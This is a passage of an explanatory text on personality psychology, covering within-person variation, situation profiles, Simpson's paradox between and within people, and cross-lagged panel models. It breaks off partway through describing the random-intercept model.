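The psychologist William Fleeson proposed connecting the large variation within persons with stable differences between them by treating a trait as a person's whole distribution of states. Almost everyone is sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, but an extravert is talkative more often. The mean of the distribution corresponds to the usual trait score, and its spread shows how variable the person is. Whole trait theory adds an explanation of how situations, interpretations and goals produce the state at each moment. For example, a woman who wants to be the centre of attention may act in a more extraverted way until she gets it.

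Lindner and colleagues' ICC of 0.16 for extraversion shows how stable differences can exist alongside large fluctuations. If two people fluctuate by the typical amount, and one is more extraverted on average than 84% of people while the other is average, the first will be the more extraverted at only about 62% of randomly chosen moments. Scores from two single surveys of the same people would correlate at 0.16, but if each score were the average of 24 surveys with independent fluctuations, the correlation would be 0.82.

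A person's average state differs somewhat from the trait that questionnaires measure. In *Personality states*, Columbus and Strandsbjerg (2025) review recent research and find both agreement and significant differences between the two. Psychologists also disagree about whether states express the trait, as in whole trait theory, or the trait consists of the states, as in a rival view that Horstmann and Ziegler mention.

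Fleeson's idea links the between-person and within-person levels one trait at a time. Two women could have identical distributions of honesty and of kindness, yet one might be kindest when she is most honest and the other when she is least honest. Their trait scores and variability would be the same. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the joint distribution, which shows which levels of honesty and kindness occur at the same moment. The explanatory part of the theory could account for the difference, since the women may have different goals, but it does not predict that everyone's states will be linked in the same way.

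### Person-specific networks

In *Consistency and Change in Idiographic Personality* (2020), Emorie Beck and Joshua Jackson start from these links and use experience sampling to describe each person's personality as a network of states. Two states are connected if they still correlate after controlling for all the others. A network can also contain delayed links, such as one from feeling anxious in the morning to being quiet in the afternoon. A common way to estimate these networks extends the method that Fisher and colleagues used to remove autocorrelation. Researchers predict each state from all the states at the previous survey to find the delayed links. The correlations among what those predictions leave unexplained give the links within the same moment. Beck and Jackson report that people have unique structures, which depend on the situations they encounter.

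This finding conflicts more with the idea of a shared structure than with whole trait theory. Fleeson's distributions describe how often each state occurs, and the networks describe how the states depend on one another, so both can be accurate for the same person. As with mutualism, a network does not rule out a common factor behind the states.

The structure of one person's traits may change even within a few weeks. *Idiographic Time-Varying Networks of Personality Facets* covers 392 people who completed 31,564 surveys, about 81 each. Over two to three weeks, the links between facets at the same moment changed in 76.8% of the networks, and the links from one moment to a later one changed in 74.5%. If these changes are real, a single factor analysis of someone's diary describes an average of several structures that held at different times.

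Some of the links in a person's estimated network may not be real. A network of 15 states has 225 possible delayed links, counting those from each state to itself, and 105 possible links within the same moment. Estimating 330 numbers from 81 surveys leaves a lot of room for error, even with methods that set weak links to zero. Letting the links change over time adds more to estimate. *From person-specific networks to personalized psychiatry* calls this the "big network, short time series" problem. It proposes that before clinicians rely on someone's network, at least 80% of the important links chosen in advance should have the same sign in two comparable periods.

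### Shared structure and individual deviations

Borkenau and Ostendorf's averaged correlations and the pooled five-factor models support a common within-person structure on average. Molenaar and Campbell's single-person factor analyses, Schock and colleagues' diaries, and Beck and Jackson's networks all indicate that many individuals do not fit this structure, though short time series exaggerate the differences between people.

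Bauditz and colleagues estimated how each Big Five state was related to each of eight perceptions of the situation, such as how pleasant it was or whether there was work to do. They did this for one group of people in group discussions and another in daily life. The 40 average relations in the discussions correlated at 0.89 with those in daily life, so the average pattern was much the same in both groups. Yet for 28 of the 40 relations in the discussions, and for all of them in daily life, the best model let the strength of the relation differ from person to person. Such a model estimates how much people differ beyond what chance would produce. These relations are between states and perceptions, not between two states, but the results make it hard to attribute all individual differences to short diaries.

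Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, build both findings into one model. The model treats each person's covariances as the sum of a structure that everyone shares, a personal deviation and noise. They tested it on simulated data in which ten people with covariances of this form answered 20 items on 30 occasions, and compared it with versions that left out either the shared structure or the personal deviations.

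| Model | New answers predicted correctly | Distance from the true structure (0 = identical, 1 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared structure only | 79% | 0.26 |
| Individual structures only | 92% | 0.53 |
| Shared structure with individual deviations | 94% | 0.13 |

The simulated people had different structures, but the model that treated each person as entirely separate estimated those structures least accurately, because 30 occasions are too few to estimate the relations among 20 items from one person's answers alone. The shared part was also large by design, which favoured the models that included it. Chen and colleagues report that the combined model also predicted answers better than existing methods in real data. The Big Five structure is therefore a reasonable first estimate for someone with a short diary, and a longer diary can show where that person departs from it.

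## Observation of behaviour across situations

Experience sampling relies on people's ratings of themselves. Other psychologists have watched what people, often children, do in different situations. They found that a person's behaviour in one kind of situation is a poor guide to their behaviour in another, even when both seem to involve the same trait. Yet the way behaviour changes across situations differs from person to person and is partly stable within each person.

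### Honesty from one test to the next

Between 1924 and 1929, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied character in American schoolchildren by giving thousands of them opportunities to cheat, steal or lie with no obvious risk of being caught. For example, children could change their answers while marking their own test papers, or keep coins that belonged to a puzzle. The correlation between one test of honesty and another averaged about 0.23, so a child's conduct on one test accounted for only about 5% of the variance in conduct on another.

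Theodore Newcomb found even less consistency in extraversion. Mischel (2004) recounts the study in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*. Newcomb collected daily records on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at table or played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14. The result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

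Walter Mischel reviewed four decades of such findings in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Children's rank order in conscientious behaviour differed substantially between the classroom and the playground, though psychologists had assumed that a more conscientious child would behave more conscientiously than other children in nearly every situation. Mischel concluded that researchers had been looking for consistency in the wrong place. Many readers thought he was denying that personality exists, and *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* (2025) still describes the book as dismissing stable traits. Mischel himself says he was arguing that a description of someone's personality has to include the situations they respond to.

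A correlation of 0.14 between situations could mean that boys behave more or less at random. It could also mean that each boy behaves predictably, but that different things provoke different boys. Researchers have to observe the same child repeatedly in the same kinds of situation to distinguish between these explanations.

### The summer-camp study

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright did this at another summer camp and published the main results in 1994. The camp was a residential treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, particularly aggression and poor self-control. The children were aged 7 to 13, and observers watched each one for an average of 167 hours over six weeks (Mischel and Shoda, 1995, *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*).

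Earlier studies had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as woodwork or the dining hall. But the same boy may meet teasing in one woodwork class and praise in the next. The team therefore asked children and staff to describe particular campers as fully as they could, and collected the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was an adult or a child. From these features the team chose five situations to record:

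- a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child
- a peer made friendly contact
- an adult praised the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult gave the child a "time out", a temporary ban from the group's activity.

For each child $i$ and situation $s$, let $p_{is}$ be how often the child showed a behaviour, such as verbal aggression, when that situation arose. The researchers compared this with the mean $m_s$ and standard deviation $d_s$ of all the children in the same situation:

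$$z_{is}=\frac{p_{is}-m_s}{d_s}$$

A child's five values of $z$ form a profile. Subtracting $m_s$ matters because most children are more aggressive after teasing than after praise. Without the subtraction, nearly every child would appear to have the same stable pattern. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* warns that profiles are easy to misinterpret unless researchers separate the average profile from the individual's deviations.

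The team then split each child's encounters into two sets, computed a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles across the situations. If children differed only in their general level of aggression and everything else were noise, these correlations would average zero, because a correlation does not depend on the overall height of a profile. The table gives the actual averages.

| Behaviour | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations only |
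|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The table has a gap because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after an adult's praise, so there were almost no differences to standardise. All four averages in the first column are larger than chance would explain, but the second column's averages for whining and prosocial talk are not. The second column's results for aggression and compliance can't be explained by some children reacting badly to anything unpleasant, because the children's patterns also varied from one unpleasant situation to another.

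Individual profiles are much less certain than the averages. The two profiles of one boy, Child 9, correlated at 0.89. He was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult warned him, but less aggressive than most when a peer approached him in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive when peers were friendly, and his two profiles correlated at 0.49. A correlation over five points has a standard error of about 0.5 if the true value is zero, so Child 28's result is weak evidence by itself. Chance would produce a correlation as high as Child 9's in about one child in fifty.

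### Two children with the same average

Suppose two boys at a similar camp, Tom and Sam, are equally aggressive on average. The percentages are invented and show the share of occasions on which each boy reacts with verbal aggression.

| | After an adult's warning | After a peer's teasing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Tom | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Sam | 10% | 60% | 35% |

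If the standard deviation across children is 10 percentage points in both situations, Tom's profile is +2 and −1, and Sam's is −1 and +2. Both boys average +0.5, so a questionnaire about aggression in general would give them the same score. But a counsellor would probably call Tom the aggressive one, and the other children would name Sam.

In a camp where half the children behave like Tom and half like Sam, aggression after warnings would correlate −1 with aggression after teasing. Someone looking for consistency across situations would find the opposite, even though every child is predictable.

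The boys' averages also depend on what happens to them. In a week with eight warnings and two incidents of teasing, Tom would average 3.8 outbursts and Sam 2.0. With two warnings and eight incidents of teasing, Tom would average 3.2 and Sam 5.0. Sam's weekly total can more than double without any change in how he reacts to either event. Wright and other colleagues later separated changes in children's behaviour that came from their surroundings from those that came from their reactions. Some children showed opposite changes in their surroundings and in their reactions, yet changed by similar amounts overall.

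People may judge their own consistency by such patterns. Mischel and Philip Peake observed 63 students at Carleton College in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library, and recorded how conscientiously they behaved. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalysed the data, the profiles of the students who considered themselves consistent had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost none. The sample is small for a comparison between subgroups, so the finding needs repeating.

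### The cognitive-affective processing system

Mischel and Shoda proposed a theory of how one unchanging personality could produce such different behaviour. They describe personality as a network of five kinds of thoughts and feelings, which they call units. The table gives an example of each kind that Tom might have after an adult warns him.

| Kind of unit | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Encoding, or how he interprets the situation | "She is humiliating me" |
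| Expectation or belief | "If I shout, she will back down" |
| Feeling | Anger |
| Goal or value | Not looking weak in front of friends |
| Competence or plan | Knowing how to walk away and calm down |

Links connect the units. Some links are positive, so that activating one unit activates the next, and others are negative, so that one unit suppresses another. A situation affects behaviour in several steps:

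1. Certain features of the situation, such as an adult's raised voice, activate an encoding.
2. The encoding activates some beliefs, feelings and goals and suppresses others.
3. These units affect one another, and some feed back. Anger may make Tom notice more signs of disrespect, which makes him angrier.
4. The resulting pattern of activation triggers a plan, and Tom shouts.
5. His shouting changes the situation, because the adult now gives him a time out.

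Teasing might activate a different encoding in Tom, such as "they are only joking", which has a negative link to anger, so he laughs. The links in his network are the same on both occasions, but teasing activates a different part of it. In Sam, the teasing could activate the sense of humiliation instead. Mischel and Shoda therefore distinguish the structure of a personality, meaning the links, from its state, meaning the units active at the moment. The state can change from minute to minute while the structure stays the same, although learning, development or biochemical changes can alter the structure too.

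They tested the idea in a computer simulation that put each of 100 people through 15 situations. The people differed only in the links in their networks and in how strongly each feature of a situation activated their units. The average stability of their profiles was 0.66, and 90 of the 100 had a stability above 0.20. Some people also showed more of the behaviour than others on average, although no unit in the network stood for a general tendency towards it. As in the mutualism model of intelligence, a stable difference between people appeared without a single inner cause.

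The simulation shows only that this can happen. Mischel and Shoda note that the size of the stabilities depended on how much randomness they built in. A network with enough free links could also reproduce almost any stable profile, so the camp results are consistent with the theory but do not test its details.

Bauditz and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the first step, interpretation. They found links between people's states and their perceptions of the situation even in video discussions, where all participants followed much the same protocol. This suggests that interpretation matters, although existing anxiety may itself lead someone to see a threat. In daily life, the links also varied with where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing, and some even reversed.

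### The reply from aggregation

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein answered Mischel's critique by pointing out that a single action is a poor measure of a trait, much as a single question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. An average over many actions is far better. If behaviours in any two situations correlate at $r$ across people, the average over $k$ situations will correlate with the average over $k$ others at

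$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

The formula assumes that all the situations are equally related. It gives 0.77 for Newcomb's $r$ of 0.14 and 21 situations, and 0.75 for Hartshorne and May's 0.23 and ten tests. So the same data show little consistency from one situation to the next but fairly reliable differences between children.

Experience sampling confirms this. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, collected reports from 42 people on 3,512 occasions and found that single responses were seldom very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be stable and consistent. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* (2021), participants' average levels of neurotic, extraverted and open experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with their averages in the next.

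Averaging helps much less in predicting a single action. In Newcomb's case, a boy's average over 21 situations would correlate at about 0.33 with his behaviour in one new situation, and even an average over infinitely many could not exceed $\sqrt{0.14}$, or 0.37. The rest of his behaviour in the new situation depends on chance and on how he responds to that particular kind of situation, both of which averaging removes. Mischel and Shoda accept that averages are useful, and compare them to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles helps, but a forecaster who recorded only averages would learn little about what produces the weather.

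Epstein and Mischel were therefore both right about the data. Tom and Sam are both somewhat more aggressive than the average child, and they react to different things.

### Dividing the variance

Later studies estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, defines the interaction between person and situation as

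$$I_{is}=X_{is}-P_i-S_s+M$$

where $X_{is}$ is the person's score in one situation, $P_i$ their average over all situations, $S_s$ the average of all people in that situation, and $M$ the overall average. For Tom after a warning, this gives 40 − 35 − 20 + 30 = 15. He is aggressive 15 percentage points more often than his own average and the group's reaction to warnings would suggest.

Lakey's review gives the following shares of the total variance. The Big Five figures are approximate.

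| Ratings | Person | Situation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety in described situations, 22 samples | 8% | 7% | 17% |
| Big Five, Dutch and Italian students | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Big Five, Dutch students, with reports by peers | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| How supportive particular people are | 27% | 7% | 62% |

In the last row, the "situations" are the people who give support, and the "persons" are the people who rate them. Only 7% of the variance reflects agreement that some people are more supportive than others. If supportiveness is a form of kindness, whether someone seems kind depends mostly on who is judging. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the raters' tastes rather than in how the supporter behaves.

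The shares also depend on the design. Situation effects will be larger in a study that includes both funerals and parties than in one that includes only parties. If each person gives only one answer per situation, a stable interaction looks the same as random error. The camp study avoided this problem because it included repeated observations of each situation.

Newer statistical models separate the two by using several measurements of each person in each context. *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* (2025) compares people's behaviour offline and online. The model treats someone's online trait as their offline trait plus a difference. The variance of this difference measures how much people differ in their response to the change of setting, and it would be zero if everyone changed by the same amount.

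The way a person's behaviour changes with the situation can itself be a trait. *Dynamic Personality Science* (2017) gives the example of task-contingent conscientiousness, which is how much a person's conscientiousness rises when a task becomes more demanding. This trait is a fairly stable difference between people, but it describes a relation within each person between task demands and conscientiousness.

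How consistently people behave across situations also depends on which situations researchers compare. In *Cross-Situational Generality and the Interpersonal Circumplex*, participants recorded their social behaviour for twenty days, including how dominant and how agreeable they were. These traits were only weakly to modestly consistent between situations that differed in power and status, such as dealing with a supervisor and with a co-worker. They were more consistent between situations defined by personal ties.

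### Narrow dispositions and a broad factor

A broad factor can appear across people even if most of each person's dispositions are narrow. Suppose honesty consists of ten separate tendencies, such as honesty with friends, with employers and with the tax office, and any two of them correlate at 0.2 across people. A single factor with loadings of 0.45 reproduces all the correlations, and the average of the ten is a fairly reliable score. But the factor accounts for only 20% of the variance in each tendency. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores higher on the factor than 84% of people will be less honest than average in about three of the ten situations.

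Honesty and kindness can correlate across people even if each person's kindness varies from one situation to another. Mischel and Shoda describe men who are unusually sensitive to rejection. Such a man may be exceptionally tender when courting a partner or about to lose her, and abusive when she pays attention to someone else. His average kindness describes neither behaviour and doesn't indicate when he will be kind.

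The effect of changing someone also depends on which part of their personality changes. If a counsellor teaches Tom to stay calm after warnings, his rate of aggression in that situation might fall from 40% to 20%. His average would then fall from 35% to 25%, and he would score as less aggressive on a general questionnaire, although he reacts to teasing as before. If the counsellor instead persuades him that people seldom mean to humiliate him, he may become calmer in every situation where he used to feel humiliated. His trait score can fall by the same amount in both cases, so measuring how far a change has spread requires testing several kinds of situation. The same applies to fine-tuned language models whose behaviour depends on context.

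## Associations that change sign between people and within them

In most of the comparisons so far, the correlation across people and the typical correlation within a person had the same sign and differed only in size. Sometimes the sign differs too, and applying the group result to one person then leads to the opposite of the correct prediction. The standard example is typing, mentioned earlier, where fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones but each typist makes more errors when hurrying.

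### Three typists

When researchers at Aalto University and the University of Cambridge collected 136 million keystrokes from 168,000 volunteers, they found that the fastest typists made fewer errors. Within one person, however, typing faster tends to produce more errors. This is a case of the speed–accuracy trade-off, which Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe as well established in cognitive psychology.

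The table shows three invented typists, each typing at three speeds. Speeds are in words per minute and errors are per 100 words.

| | Slow | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 words, 8 errors | 40 words, 10 errors | 50 words, 12 errors |
| Ben | 50 words, 5 errors | 60 words, 7 errors | 70 words, 9 errors |
| Cal | 70 words, 2 errors | 80 words, 4 errors | 90 words, 6 errors |

The slope within Ana, and the slope across the three typists' averages, are

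$$\frac{12-8}{50-30}=0.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4-10}{80-40}=-0.15$$

Ben and Cal have the same slope as Ana. A line through all nine observations has a slope of −0.08, because it mixes the slope within each typist with the slope across the typists' averages. An employer who knew only the averages might tell Ben to type 10 words a minute faster and expect 1.5 fewer errors per 100 words, but Ben would make 2 more.

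The difference between the slopes comes from skill, which makes a typist both faster and more accurate. Let $k$ be a typist's skill, measured by their normal speed, and $h$ how much they are hurrying. Every number in the table then follows from

$$\text{speed}=k+h \qquad\qquad \text{errors}=16-0.15\,k+0.2\,h$$

"Making Ben faster" can therefore mean getting him to hurry, which raises his errors, or improving his skill. If a course raises his skill by 10 words a minute, his errors fall by 1.5, as the slope across people suggested. But the employer couldn't have known this from the averages, because a gain in one person's skill need not have the same effect as an equal difference in skill between two people.

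Boker and Martin (2018), in *A Conversation between Theory, Methods, and Data*, add the effect of training, using simulated data. Their typist becomes both faster and more accurate over 100 sessions, so speed and accuracy are positively correlated within this person over the whole period, but they are negatively correlated over any ten sessions in a row. Boker and Martin explain this by distinguishing a typist's goals, which can change from minute to minute, from capacities such as coordination, which change slowly with practice.

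### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

In Simpson's paradox, an association in a whole population has the opposite sign in every subgroup. Kievit and colleagues give a simplified version of a famous case, in which the University of California at Berkeley accepted 84% of male applicants and 78% of female applicants. Yet one faculty accepted 97% of women and 91% of men, and the other accepted 33% of women and 20% of men. The overall rate was lower for women because a larger share of women than men had applied to the stricter faculty. In the typing example, each typist is a subgroup.

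The ecological fallacy is the mistake of taking a result about a group to be a result about its members. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, give the example of a researcher who finds that couples who argue more also feel closer, and then writes that arguing with a partner helps a spouse feel closer. The change from the plural "couples" to the singular "a spouse" is easy to miss. The researcher commits the fallacy even if arguing does bring spouses closer, because the finding about couples doesn't show it. An analyst who finds opposite associations between people and within them commits no fallacy if they treat the two as separate results.

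*Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* (Moeller, 2022) treats Simpson's paradox and a lack of ergodicity as the same problem, but a process can be non-ergodic even when an association has the same sign between people and within them.

Warnings may not prevent the mistake. Kievit and colleagues describe five experiments by Klaus Fiedler and others, who gave people admissions figures like Berkeley's. Many participants correctly reported that one school was stricter, that more women had applied to it, and that women did better in both schools, but still concluded that the university discriminated against women.

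### Stress and effort in 115 managers

The clearest measured reversal between two of the Big Five comes from *It depends how you look at it* (Beckmann, Wood and Minbashian, 2010). Across people, neuroticism and conscientiousness have one of the most reliable correlations in the Big Five, which an earlier meta-analysis put at −0.52 after correcting for measurement error. Beckmann and colleagues gave handheld computers to 115 managers at large Australian companies and prompted them five times each working day for three weeks. The managers rated how tense, stressed or frustrated they felt, and how hard and how systematically they were working. They submitted 4,378 reports, about 38 each.

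Across the managers, neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at −0.45 on a questionnaire and at −0.26 when each manager's momentary ratings were averaged. Within managers, the average correlation was +0.11. The last two figures come from the same answers to the same items, so a difference between questionnaires can't explain the change of sign.

The average within-person correlation is positive but small, and in 28% of the managers the correlation was negative, as it is across people. This is therefore a reversal of averages, not Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. Managers' trait scores also did not predict the sign of their own correlations.

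About half of the variance in neuroticism and a quarter of the variance in conscientiousness lay between people. With those shares, the between-person and within-person correlations almost cancel, so a survey of a single moment would have missed both relations and given a correlation of about −0.02.

Beckmann and colleagues suggest that deadlines make managers both work harder and feel worse, or that concentrated effort is itself unpleasant. Their data can't distinguish between the two. Either would make stress and effort rise together in a demanding job, where conscientious work is rewarded, but perhaps not on holiday. The negative correlation across people needs a separate explanation. Some of that correlation may arise because some people want to look both calm and hard-working.

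### Confidence and performance

Psychologists have argued longest over self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a particular task. Albert Bandura, who developed the concept, argued that self-efficacy improves performance. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) acknowledge in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* that hundreds of studies have found a positive relationship, but they point to several that found a negative one when they compared each person with themselves over time.

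One of the later studies, *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, followed 63 undergraduates through five exams. About two days before each exam, the students estimated the grade they would get if they took it immediately. More confident students got better results than less confident ones, but when a student was more confident than usual, they tended to be less motivated and to do worse than usual. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) also found a positive association between people and a negative one within them, among people practising an air traffic control task.

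The likely third variable across people is ability, since able students tend to be both successful and confident. Within one student, confidence can reduce effort, because someone who feels ready for an exam may stop studying early. Beck and Schmidt (2018), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, describe an experiment by Vancouver and others that separates the decision to try from the decision about how much effort to make. Participants had three minutes to click on as many moving squares as they could, and chose beforehand how long to spend on each one, up to ten seconds. They were less confident about hitting small squares and more likely to skip them, but when they did decide to try, they gave small squares more time than large ones.

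Spending less time on an easy task can also be sensible. Beck and Schmidt found that people taking a mathematics test spent less time when they felt confident, but mainly if time was short, and that under time pressure a moderate amount of time per problem gave the best overall score. Spending less time on one problem can lower a person's performance on it but raise their total score.

### Objections to the self-efficacy findings

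Bandura and Edwin Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that nine meta-analyses contradict the negative findings. To the extent that those analyses compare different people, they are weak evidence against a reversal within one person, because both sides expect a positive relation across people.

Bandura also criticised the studies that used Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours. He thought the game depended too much on guessing for self-efficacy to mean much. Vancouver replies in *Response to Bandura* that players' average confidence correlated at 0.54 with their average performance, which would not happen in a game of pure luck.

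The exam result is less robust. When Bandura's side repeated the analysis with newer software, the negative relation with exam performance was no longer statistically significant. Vancouver got the same result, with the p-value rising from 0.046 to 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. He notes that the estimated effect did not change and that the negative relation with effort, such as planned study time, remained. But he calls the effect on performance weak and says he had not expected to find it in that study.

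*A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (Sitzmann and Yeo, 2013) poses a more serious challenge. It found a within-person correlation of +0.23 between self-efficacy and performance, which fell to a non-significant 0.06 after steady trends were controlled for. People who practise a task tend to become both better and more confident, and this appears to account for most of the positive correlation. The causation may also run mainly from performance to confidence. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* found that, in both class exams and a computerised learning task, good performance raised later self-efficacy, but self-efficacy did not raise later performance.

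Typically, then, the correlation is clearly positive between people and almost zero within them. The sign seems to reverse only in tasks where confidence leads people to make too little effort.

The negative effect of self-efficacy can also appear between people when experimental control breaks the usual link between confidence and ability. In an experiment comparing different people, Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues found that higher self-efficacy lowered both motivation and the quality of the work, although people also took on more tasks. The sign of the effect depends on what makes confidence vary, and those causes usually differ between ordinary between-person and within-person comparisons.

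### How common reversals are

Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers filled tables of three yes-or-no variables with random numbers. In 1.67% of the tables, the association within both subgroups had the opposite sign to the overall association. This figure can't be used to estimate how often reversals occur in psychology, where variables aren't random. Published cases are also a poor guide, because journals may favour striking reversals while researchers may leave confusing results unpublished.

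The correlation across people and the average correlation within them seem to differ in size much more often than in sign. In the nine comparisons by Fisher and colleagues, the within-person average never had the opposite sign to the correlation across people, although the two differed by as much as 0.31. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, point out that controlling for a third variable can shrink or enlarge an association as well as reverse it. Reversals in individual people are more common than reversals of the average. In the data on fear and avoidance, the average within-person correlation was positive, but about one person in seven probably had a negative correlation.

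Some apparent reversals come from comparing different things. Kievit and colleagues report that more intelligent children drink more alcohol as adults, while drinking impairs a person's thinking. The findings come from real data in separate studies, but the graph that combines them is simulated. The first finding relates childhood test scores to habits decades later, and the second covers the hours after a drink. The findings are compatible, because a lasting difference between people and a short-term effect within a person can easily have opposite signs.

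A negative estimate can also come from a model that assumes the wrong delay between cause and effect. Statistical Horizons, a site about statistical methods, reports a proof that an immediate positive effect will often look negative in such a model. The warning applies to any study that uses one day's ratings to predict the next day's behaviour.

### When to expect a reversal

The typing example suggests that a reversal is likely when people differ in a resource that helps both outcomes, while each person has to give up some of one outcome to get more of the other. The resource can be skill, time, money or energy.

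People must also differ more in the resource than in how they usually make the trade-off. Suppose some typists habitually hurry, and let $m$ be a typist's usual level of haste. If haste is unrelated to skill, the covariance between speed and errors across typists' averages is

$$-0.15\operatorname{Var}(k)+0.2\operatorname{Var}(m)$$

The correlation between speed and errors across typists is negative only if skill varies at least a third more than habitual haste. In an office where everyone passed the same typing test, skill may vary too little for the correlation to be negative. The fastest typists would then be the ones who always rush, and they would make the most errors. Speed and errors would be positively correlated both across typists and within each typist.

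Honesty and kindness could meet these conditions when managers give feedback. A tactful manager can tell employees more of the truth and hurt them less, so the two traits would be positively correlated across managers. But if one manager decides to be franker about poor work without becoming more tactful, she will probably hurt people more. Teaching her tact would then make her both more honest and kinder, whereas telling her to be blunt would make her more honest but less kind. Returning a lost wallet doesn't require her to be less kind, so there is no reason to expect a reversal in that case.

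## Panel studies and the models that separate two kinds of association

Diaries and experience sampling cover days or weeks. Psychologists mostly use panel studies to investigate whether one characteristic leads to changes in another over months or years. These studies measure hundreds or thousands of people in a few rounds, or waves. For decades, psychologists analysed the results with a model that mixes differences between people with changes within them. A newer model separates the two and often produces different results from the same data.

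The number of waves matters for separating the two kinds of association. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) describes a review of 270 studies of how two variables affect each other over time. More than 90% used the older model, 39% had only two waves, and another 33% had three.

### The cross-lagged panel model

The older model is the cross-lagged panel model. Psychologists have used it, for example, to study self-esteem and depression. According to the vulnerability hypothesis, low self-esteem leads to depression. According to the scar hypothesis, depression damages self-esteem. Let $x_{it}$ be the self-esteem of person $i$ at wave $t$, and $y_{it}$ the same person's depressive symptoms. The model is

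$$x_{it}=\alpha_x+\beta_x\,x_{i,t-1}+\gamma_x\,y_{i,t-1}+d_{x,it}$$
$$y_{it}=\alpha_y+\beta_y\,y_{i,t-1}+\gamma_y\,x_{i,t-1}+d_{y,it}$$

Each $\alpha$ is a constant, and each $d$ is the part of a score that the previous wave doesn't predict. The autoregressive coefficients $\beta$ measure how far people keep their positions relative to one another from wave to wave. Researchers care about the cross-lagged coefficients $\gamma$. If $\gamma_y$ is negative, among people who were equally depressed at the last wave, those who had lower self-esteem then are more depressed now, on average. Many researchers took this as evidence that low self-esteem had made them more depressed.

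However, $\gamma_y$ compares different people who happened to have the same depression score. It doesn't compare anyone with themselves at another time.

### How stable differences create apparent effects

Suppose self-esteem and depression have no effect on each other. Everyone has a stable level of both, people with low self-esteem are usually more depressed, and each wave's scores vary randomly around these levels. Two women, Ruth and Nora, have the same depression score at the first wave, but Ruth has much lower self-esteem. Ruth is therefore probably the more depressed of the two in general, and her first score was below her usual level. By the next wave, her depression will probably have returned to that level. A researcher who uses the cross-lagged model will find that low self-esteem is followed by higher depression.

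The size of this false effect follows from the usual formula for a regression with two predictors. If $r$ is the cross-sectional correlation between self-esteem and depression, and both variables have a variance of 1, then

$$\gamma_y=\frac{r\,(1-ICC_y)}{1-r^2}\qquad\qquad \gamma_x=\frac{r\,(1-ICC_x)}{1-r^2}$$

The false effect disappears only if the two variables are uncorrelated or the outcome is perfectly stable. Suppose the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.7 for self-esteem and 0.4 for depression, and people's stable levels correlate at −0.5. The cross-sectional correlation is then −0.26. The model gives an effect of −0.17 from self-esteem to depression and −0.09 from depression to self-esteem, although both true effects are zero. Self-esteem seems twice as influential only because it is more stable.

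These invented figures are close to published ones. *Testing Prospective Effects in Longitudinal Research* (Orth, Clark and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 77 longitudinal studies that put the vulnerability effect at −0.16 and the scar effect at −0.08. The resemblance shows that the cross-lagged model could produce the published figures even if there were no real effect, though it doesn't prove that the published effects are false.

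The problem also seems to be common. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* applied the model to randomly selected pairs of variables from a large longitudinal study, with cross-sectional correlations between 0.20 and 0.70, and found evidence of causal effects for almost all of them. It is hard to believe that almost all of those pairs are causally related, though a few may be.

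Data from many waves can reveal the mistake. The cross-lagged model implies that the correlation between people's earlier and later scores falls towards zero as the time between them grows. The longest study that Orth and colleagues analysed has eleven waves, two years apart. The model's coefficients for that study imply a correlation of about 0.01 between self-esteem at the first wave and self-esteem twenty years later. Orth and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since correlations for the Big Five level off at around 0.40 to 0.50.

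### The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model

Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that stable differences can mislead researchers about whether an effect exists, which variable has the larger effect, and whether the effect is positive or negative. They proposed a model that first divides every score into three parts:

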